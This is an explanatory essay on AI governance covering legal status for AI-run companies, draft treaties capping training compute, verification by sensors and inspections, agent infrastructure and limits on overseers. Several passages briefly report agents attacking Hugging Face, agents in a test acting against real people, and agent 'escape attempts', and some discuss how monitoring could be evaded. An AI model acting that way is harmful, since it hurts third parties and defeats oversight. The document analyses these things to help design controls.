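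*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that an AI-run company could do business without human shareholders under Argentina's plan. The most autonomous form of company is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. Even this form would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

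The bill has moved slowly. In June the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee amid objections about responsibility, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the committee took it up again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It had still not become law in late September, when Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, reported that technology analysts were calling it a "leap into the void".

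Delaware's July 2026 proposal would create a new legal entity called an "Artificial Intelligence Company", according to Hadfield and colleagues. It could matter more than Argentina's, because about two thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware bills that haven't passed lapse after a general election, so unless this one passed before November, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Both proposals have a partial precedent in Wyoming, which since 2021 has allowed companies managed by an algorithm, provided that someone can update the code.

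Hadfield and colleagues give several reasons to consider legal status for agents. A company run by an agent could pay taxes and owe duties to its customers, who might refuse to deal with an agent they couldn't sue. Lawmakers could also choose which rights to grant. A company with $1 million in the bank and an address for legal papers is easier to sue and collect damages from than an anonymous agent with a cryptocurrency wallet.

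But Hadfield and colleagues also warn that the same company could protect the people behind it from liability. Suppose a trader puts $10,000 into an agent-run company and the agent does $5 million of damage. The victims may get only the $10,000, whereas they could have pursued everything the trader owned if the trader had run the agent directly.

Taxi owners have for decades limited their liability by splitting their fleets among many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make the owner personally liable. An AI agent could set up many more such companies, and much faster, than a person could.

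Legal status would be most useful for an agent whose principal cannot be found, but nobody can make such an agent register a company. If the principal is known, victims can already sue that person, and registering a company for the agent may do little except limit how much they recover. Fines change how ordinary companies behave because people lose money or their jobs, but losing money may not deter an agent.

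The case for legal status would be much stronger if each company had to hold cash or insurance in proportion to the damage its agent could do, and if its owners remained liable for their own carelessness. Argentina's rule, which gives promoters unlimited liability, partly meets these conditions. But if that liability covers only obligations that arose when the company was formed, someone harmed a year later could collect only what the company had left.

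## International agreements and inspection

Courts can collect damages only from people and assets within their reach, and most controls on chips, developers and agents also apply only within a country's borders. Smugglers move chips between countries. Anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad, and an agent in one country can attack a computer in another within seconds. If one government limits training, a developer can rent a data centre in a country that doesn't.

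Governments also fear that strict rules will help their rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It guesses that if the United States alone halted development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark to explain why states want ways to check on each other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Chinese lawmakers have backed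 away from stricter rules for much the same reason.

A treaty limiting general-purpose AI would need five parts. The first is a rule that sets a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs. The second is a declaration by each country of its chips, data centres and large training runs, and the third is a way to verify that these declarations are true and complete. The fourth is a response to cheating, and the fifth is a procedure for changing the rule. That procedure matters more for AI than for most weapons because the technology changes so quickly.

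### A cap on training and a cap on speed

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used to train AI and to run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists the caps as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running. Developers would need a licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. The training cap is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a run of that size would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

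A system running at the speed cap would reach the training cap after

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Inspectors who visited every three months would therefore see any new training run at least once before it broke the cap. A run ten times over the cap would take more than three years. The licensing thresholds have the same ratio, so they also give 116 days.

At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the speed cap corresponds to 100,000 chips, half as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. If the cap covered training as well as everyday use, some existing machines would exceed it.

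The speed cap allows more everyday use than it appears to. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so at the cap it could process 50 million tokens a second, enough for ten million agents working at five tokens a second each. The treaty would have to apply the cap to the combined total of all the copies one operator runs, because a separate cap for each agent would restrict hardly anyone.

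Aguirre would enforce the caps through law and through security features in the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposal includes a chip registry and kill switches but no on-site inspectors and no way to find hidden data centres. It would therefore do little about undeclared chips that lack the security features.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. They propose much lower limits than Aguirre does and describe their institutions in more detail.

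| | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Permission needed above | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware limit | 10^20 FLOP per second | More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, only at monitored sites |
| Who decides | National governments at first, with treaties later | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it |
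| Enforcement | Limits in chips, licences and strict liability | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above MIRI's cap. Under the cap, people could keep using those models but not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Smaller groups of chips could therefore stay outside the system without much risk.

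Each country would have 120 days to declare its larger clusters and move them to monitored sites, and would update its declaration every 90 days. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections anyway, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

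Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft needs a similar rule, because otherwise its most important inspections may never happen.

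If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to bombing a data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise, so the main deterrent between the two largest members would probably be the threat to leave the treaty and start racing again.

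### What inspectors could check

| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips that never reach a declared site | Who owns how many chips | Feasible now for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Site inspections | Undeclared chips, and chips running when they should be off | Equipment, layout and possibly military work | Close to existing nuclear practice |
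| Energy and satellite data | Large undeclared data centres | Little from satellites; more from electricity bills | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Network and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Little, if the sensors are well designed | Designs and laboratory tests |
| Re-running samples | False accounts of what the chips did | Models, data and code, unless the work happens in a sealed facility | Needs research and new facilities |
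| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that a willing person knows about | Anything that person knows | Possible within a year |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its survey of large data centres, which relied on public sources, matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them, and location checks could help confirm where they go.

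Satellites can find a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because cooling equipment that size looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state that tries to hide a site may be able to conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with up to 100,000 chips. Electricity records help identify data centres, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

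How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed. The chips would pass MIRI's cap in three days but take almost eight years to reach Aguirre's. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits much more powerful AI.

**Sensors on networks.** Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would let inspectors check a data centre's traffic without reading it:

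1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, computes a hash of each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the original data. A passive splitter in the optical cable shows the operator everything that the inspectors receive.
3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. A sealed facility repeats the declared work, checks that the results match and tells the inspectors only whether they do.

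A random check of 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record if one in a thousand is false, but only a 0.3 percent chance if one in a million is. The method is therefore better at catching someone who copies out a large model than someone who sends out a short answer.

The device also scrambles the timing of traffic and rewrites its spare fields, because an operator could hide messages in either. It stops the results of secret training from being exported over those cables, but not the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks. The device was still a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

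**Power sensors.** Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The detection software learned from recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. The test used a tiny model with 168 million parameters. If the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would need to control the recording process.

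**Re-running samples.** Inspectors can check declared training much as they check the traffic. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random. A trusted computer starts from the earlier copy, repeats the declared training and checks whether it arrives at the later one. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly, and researchers still have to work out how large a mismatch to allow. An operator could also leave a job off the list, so Baker and colleagues would compare the total declared work with an estimate of everything the chips did, based on power readings.

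*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes and interviews as high. MIRI's draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and void contracts that forbid them to speak. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. As AI agents take over more research, secret projects will need fewer people, which will make whistleblowing less reliable.

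Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers: features built into chips, network sensors, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer missed half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, all six together would miss 1.6 percent. In practice, a state that kept a site secret and staffed it with loyal people could defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

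### Caps that go stale

Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in ten years, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues put the fall at a factor of three each year. To keep allowing only the same level of ability, a cap that starts at C would have to fall after t years to

C / 3^t

At that rate, Aguirre's cap would have to drop to MIRI's 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years. By then, the hardware needed to violate the cap would fit in a building that satellites can't identify.

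Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be based inside some organisations. This monitoring is feasible for large laboratories, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. It is much less feasible for a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers. Yet a single invention, the transformer (the design behind most language models), was worth about two years of normal progress.

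The head of MIRI's technical body could also lower a cap immediately for 30 days, but either the United States or China could then veto the change. Regular reviews would come every three years, and efficiency could improve 27-fold between them. If the cap instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to cancel the cut, neither could block it alone. Even a cap that lags behind efficiency gains slows developers, because they can't combine better methods with more chips.

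Models are so easy to copy that no country can prove it has deleted every copy of one, whereas inspectors of a nuclear treaty can watch a country cut up a missile. A treaty therefore works best if it takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is harder and more intrusive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. In November 2026, Britain's prime minister warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. If so, a treaty that limits only training is already nearly out of date.

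### Spies and cheats

Inspectors could steal trade secrets or learn about military projects, and governments could use the same powers to watch their own researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse verification tools and that research on these tools could help others evade them. Hashes and sealed facilities address much of the concern about trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would also limit inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and small companies. MIRI's cap is too low to exempt them, because it would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s.

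Military sites are harder to inspect. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors there, but a rival would fear a secret military project most. I expect governments to accept sensors that release very little information before they accept foreign inspectors.

Critics can also argue that a treaty restrains only those who intend to obey it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, so the example is more an argument for verification than against treaties. North Korea is a harder case because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb despite the threat of sanctions. MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing country to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large computing clusters, but a country determined to build superintelligence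 would probably refuse.

Cheating would still take time and chips. The hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's cap before inspectors could arrive, but it would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for California's rules on frontier models. During those months, satellites, intelligence agencies or employees could reveal the site. Countries outside the treaty would also struggle to buy chips, because members could sell to them only with special permission.

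### Where governments stand

The most prominent proposal in late 2026 is also one of the mildest. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
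- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

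The compact has only some parts of a full treaty, namely a broad rule and the beginnings of declarations and verification. The announcement includes no limit on compute, no penalty for cheating and no process for changing the rules, and it names no other government that has agreed to them. G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, and their declarations aren't legally binding.

Burnham had already presented Britain as an honest broker in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs support from the United States and China.

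China has been more willing than the United States to endorse international AI governance, at least in its public statements. It signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But in its proposals, China emphasises every country's right to develop AI and objects to technology blockades such as American chip controls. The proposals don't include a cap on training.

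The United States has aimed to stay ahead in AI. In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the country rejected centralised international control of AI. Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on keeping advanced chips out of China. The United States could therefore offer access to chips in negotiations, because MIRI's draft agreement would normally allow chip sales between members. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that if inspectors could confirm how foreign buyers use their chips, the United States could replace some export bans with narrower rules.

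Aguirre thinks the fear of losing the race is misplaced. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls the contest "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". This argument would persuade a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence, but not one that expects to use it as a weapon.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was ready for their treaty in 2025, and describe how countries might build up to it. The first steps would be joint declarations and research on verification, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of the largest training runs. The two powers made one small start in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to verify this. Advance notice of training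 runs would be a practical addition to the Manchester Compact, because the EU already requires developers to report their largest models.

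## Who should build and run the infrastructure, and who checks them

Even with a treaty, each country would have to decide who builds and runs its registries, monitoring systems and off switches. Companies have built most of what exists so far, including the main protocols for agents and Nvidia's chip-tracking tool. The researcher Alan Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that governments mostly don't need to take over, even though they build roads and helped to create the early internet.

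### What companies will build on their own

Chan's argument rests on customers being willing to pay for much of the infrastructure that Chan and colleagues catalogued. People are more willing to use an agent they can control, so developers have good reason to offer spending limits, undo buttons and sandboxes that preview an agent's actions. An agent is also worth more if it can interact with websites and other agents. Website operators want to block spam but admit agents that buy things, so both sides gain from a way to recognise legitimate agents.

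Companies have less reason to reduce risks that fall on everyone. If several businesses use the same AI company's agent to manage their stock, an attacker who puts one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all of their agents. Competitors would have to pool data about their agents to spot the attack, and someone might have to halt agents across a whole industry to stop it. Suppose such a system cost one company $3 million a year and prevented $10 million of expected damage, but only $1 million of that damage would have fallen on the company and its customers. The company would lose $2 million by paying for it.

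Chan thinks the case for government involvement is stronger here, and points to finance. The United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis, to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 crash.

Companies' interests can also differ from their users'. A developer that earned a commission on purchases might set a high default spending limit or make the undo button hard to find. Credit cards had a similar problem until regulation made it easier to dispute fraudulent charges.

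### Security, neutrality and interoperability

Chan then asks whether privately built infrastructure would be secure against attackers, neutral between different companies' agents, and interoperable with rival systems that do the same job.

Chan is fairly optimistic about security. Companies may spend too little on it because customers rarely notice security until it fails. But private companies championed HTTPS, and many have reputations that depend on security. Chan expects companies to fix weaknesses as incidents reveal them. Waiting for incidents is tolerable for a shopping agent, but less so for a registry, where a single breach could expose every user.

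Chan had not yet seen evidence of problems with neutrality or interoperability, but companies have a motive to cause them. A platform could give its own agents faster access or secretly exempt them from anti-bot checks. It could also stop an agent from taking its reputation to a rival platform, much as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, and Perplexity accused Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, of bullying a competitor. It is fair for a shop to object to agents that hide what they are, but a shop with its own agent is poorly placed to decide which others to admit, because it competes with them.

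There has been more progress on interoperability. Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol to the nonprofit Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to a new fund within the foundation in December, so neither company can now change its protocol on its own to shut out rivals.

Chan identifies only one gap that clearly requires a government to fill. If an agent has to present an official ID, the state must provide a way to check that the ID is genuine, for instance by publishing the key that verifies its signature. Otherwise, Chan wants governments mainly to monitor. Consumer agencies would test new agents, cybersecurity agencies would look for vulnerabilities, and other agencies would track where people use agents, especially in critical infrastructure. If private systems were failing, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards,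 or set up public institutions. Chan warns that officials may lack the skills to build such systems and that people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 change the answer

The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Chan wrote, supports a larger government role in two ways. First, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to control its own agents and still missed three chances to stop them. Chan assumes that companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, but concedes that organisational inertia can prevent this. Second, OpenAI and Hugging Face failed to combine what they knew, and a shared monitoring body might have traced the agents to OpenAI sooner.

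The same events can support Chan's original answer. A private company detected the attack and cut the agents off. The UK AI Security Institute is probably as well qualified as any public body, but it took three days to notice that agents in its own test were acting against real people. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring without a law requiring it, which fits Chan's prediction that companies improve after incidents.

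The incidents therefore give little reason for governments to build the tools, but good reason for them to set minimum standards and check that developers meet them. For example, a government could require developers to pause a test after certain alarms without building any software itself. Chan's condition for governments to go beyond watching was evidence that private actors had failed. The July incidents provided that evidence for monitoring inside AI companies, but not for payments, protocols or agent IDs.

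### When the infrastructure is the danger

A chip register, an agent registry, activity logs and a remote stop would each give someone limited power, but whoever controlled all four could see much of what people ask AI to do and cut off anyone they chose. A government could look up who had used an agent to organise a protest, or order agents to refuse questions about a scandal. Officials could revoke the IDs of an opposition party's agents a week before an election. A company that ran the registry could delay approving its competitors' agents. As people hand more work to agents, someone trying to seize power would gain more by switching off everyone else's agents.

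Outsiders can take over such systems too. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to calls on about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had included the software for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone wasn't using it. In 2024, Chinese hackers got into American phone companies' networks, including systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

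### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes perhaps the most extreme monitoring system anyone has proposed. It would use AI to monitor people, rather than monitor AI itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries.

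Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is over 8,000 people, and states would have to catch every one of them beforehand.

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could use the system.

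Bostrom estimates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, they would take up less than 1 percent of world output. For today's population that comes to nearly $1.2 trillion a year. If each person set off one false alarm a month and an officer needed ten minutes to clear it, the system would need about 11 million officers, each clearing alarms for six hours a day, 250 days a year.

The argument for building the system early is that it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread in hours or days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk. Still, starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

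As safeguards, Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission for the system to run, and showing each official only the information they need, with faces and names removed where possible. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised recording, and it goes to the authorities only if at least 10 think it needs investigating. This works well if people seldom make mistakes. If each viewer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3 percent of innocent recordings would go to the authorities, but if that chance were 10 percent, 55 percent of them would. Bostrom acknowledges that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that even a well-run system might inspire copies without the safeguards.

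Bostrom does not decide whether the world should build any of this. In an online discussion titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an early reader said the panopticon was clearly an extreme hypothetical, but predicted that people would report it as a recommendation.

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of humanity or halves the world economy for more than a decade. Tabarrok replies that states and empires have come closest to causing such an event. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that having the power to prevent disasters wouldn't ensure that it used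 that power well. To stay in control, it would want sole possession of the most dangerous weapons and an AI that watched everyone. This is a strong objection to a global surveillance state but not to all oversight, since Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to making such proposals in the name of humanity as a whole. They warn that, in practice, a global security elite might decide what humanity needs and serve existing powers. They also point out that a risk, unlike a direct and looming threat, can be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a risk can therefore go on indefinitely, because nobody can show that it has passed.

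Another criticism is that repression creates enemies. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. A novel is weak evidence, and the size of the effect matters. Repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by 100 to cancel the benefit of surveillance that stopped 99 percent of attacks, but would only have to double it if surveillance stopped half. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could act on the dangerous ones without watching everybody.

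AI oversight can be much narrower than a freedom tag because it can focus on data centres, large chip rentals and agents with dangerous permissions. But people tell their agents about their health, money and relationships, so a complete archive of agent logs would reveal nearly as much about some people as a camera would.

### Limits on the overseers

Designers can make abuse harder to commit and easier to notice, though this usually slows things down somewhat. The table lists the main methods, how each might apply to AI, and a similar arrangement already in use.

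| Safeguard | Use in AI oversight | Similar arrangement in use | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated powers | One body registers agents, another investigates and a third orders stops | American air safety, where the agency that investigates crashes can't ground aircraft | Hours to days for each handover |
| Escrow | A third party holds the names behind agent IDs | Internet domain registrars deposit customer records with an outside company | None until someone needs the data, then hours to days |
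| Court orders | A judge decides whether to reveal a principal | Phone taps in most democracies | Hours to weeks, less in emergencies |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Companies calculate joint statistics without sharing their data | Boston employers have measured pay gaps this way | Little for simple totals, but complex analysis can take thousands of times longer |
| Several keys | A shutdown needs several people's approval | Ceremonies for the main key to the internet's domain name system | Minutes if the holders are on call, days if they must travel |
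| Public logs | Anyone can see each use of a power | Public records of website certificates | Seconds |
| Expiry dates | Powers lapse unless lawmakers renew them | Parts of the USA Patriot Act, one of which lapsed in 2020 | None, but a power may lapse when people need it |

Most of these examples come from outside AI. One exception is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a record of the software its servers run, and phones send data only to servers running software listed in it.

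**Joint totals.** Privacy-preserving computation could support the pooled monitoring that Chan has in mind. Suppose three companies want to know how many escape attempts their agents made in total, but none will reveal its own number. A company with 12 attempts splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 512, 803 and 697, which add up to 12 if the thousands are ignored. It sends each part to a different server, and the other companies do the same. Each server then publishes the sum of the parts it received. Adding the three sums, and again ignoring the thousands, gives the total. A server learns nothing about any one company unless all three servers collude. The method doesn't stop a company from entering a false number.

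**Several keys.** A rule that requires more keys prevents more abuse but makes a legitimate stop more likely to fail. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of agreeing to a wrongful shutdown, and the rule requires k of them, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. Suppose five holders each have a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 20 percent chance of being unreachable when needed.

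| Keys required | Corrupt holders can stop the system | Too few holders within reach for a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 of 5 | almost never | 67 percent |

Requiring three of five key holders is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent. Five officials in one government aren't independent, because the same leader can pressure all of them. Equipment can also fail. In February 2020, the domain name system's administrators postponed a key ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open.

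A court that hears only the government's side can become a formality. From 1979 to 2012, the secret American court that reviews intelligence surveillance requests rejected about a dozen of roughly 34,000, though officials revised or withdrew some weak ones first. Public logs have a better record. In 2015, Google used a public log of website certificates to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's website without permission. But somebody has to read the log, and an investigator can't publish a suspect's name during an investigation. Officials could publish the number and type of orders immediately and the details later.

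Speed matters most when stopping an agent. The July attack moved too fast for a judge to intervene, but OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could have stopped them without any government power. The powers that must be used quickly can therefore be narrow, such as a company pausing its own test. An order to shut down a model for everyone could require approval from several keyholders and expire within days unless a judge extended it. Revealing who owns an agent is seldom as urgent, because a service can block an agent's ID without knowing who owns it.

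### Sixteen institutions for agent societies

These safeguards need someone to operate them, and Ruan's *Governance by Design* (April 2026) tried to measure how many of the necessary institutions exist. The paper starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four, giving sixteen institutions, including production, law-making, courts and certification. Each institution gets four yes-or-no scores, for whether it has technical infrastructure, has working procedures, coordinates with other institutions and is based on written principles.

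Ruan applied the 64 scores to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and the projects around it. These include a marketplace for add-ons and Moltbook, a social network for agents that Meta bought in March 2026. Twelve of the 64 scores were positive, with nine for infrastructure, three for working procedures and none for coordination or written principles. Ruan compares the result to a city with police but no courts. Seven institutions, including courts, a constitution and any body that monitors whether agents keep to human values, scored zero on everything.

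The percentage deserves little trust. Ruan says that at most 19 percent exists, but also reports that generous scoring gives 30 percent. Ruan scores the law-making institution zero out of four in the text but one in the table. Two raters agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82, which implies that they differed on only three or four scores. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that Parsons's categories suit software agents. Every score also counts equally, so the institution for "kinship and socialization" counts as much as the courts. Ruan calls the framework an interpretive aid rather than a testable claim. Ruan also works at a blockchain foundation and recommends blockchain tools for many of the gaps.

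The broad pattern is more believable because it holds under both strict and generous scoring. Developers have built payment systems and protocols much faster than systems for settling disputes or hearing appeals. Ruan's explanation, which is close to Chan's, is that courts and value monitoring earn their builders no direct revenue.

Ruan also warns that half-built institutions can be worse than none. If a body could expel agents but no court could hear appeals, the agents' owners would have no remedy. Large companies might also capture the new institutions. Ruan suggests voting rules that limit the influence of wealth, delays before major changes and a right to leave, but notes that fake accounts and low turnout have undermined such schemes.

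### Who pays

Ruan would fund institutions for agents from existing regulators' budgets, fees on agents' transactions and endowed foundations. Ruan thinks they could start on $1 million to $5 million a year. By comparison, Ruan puts the annual budget of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, at about $150 million. The starting budget would pay for a small office but not much monitoring. At the $100,000 per reviewer assumed in the earlier monitoring example, $5 million would pay for 50 reviewers, a tenth of the number required in that example.

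A fee of 0.1 percent on agents' payments would raise $5 million a year once agents spent $5 billion a year, and would match ICANN's budget once they spent $150 billion. It would miss agents that do harm without buying anything, and it would give users a reason to switch to payment systems that didn't charge it. A fee for each agent ID would be awkward because a copy of an agent may last less than a second, so a registry would do better to charge the principal.

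For risks that fall on everyone, a levy on the largest developers makes more sense because their models create much of the risk. Drug companies already pay for much of the FDA's drug review, but the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, which gives companies some influence over their regulator. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the levy in law and paying it into a fund that no developer could cut off after a harsh report. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers works out to about $3.3 billion a year in AI spending. If five companies at that threshold each paid 1 percent of their AI spending, the levy would raise about $167 million a year, slightly more than ICANN's budget.
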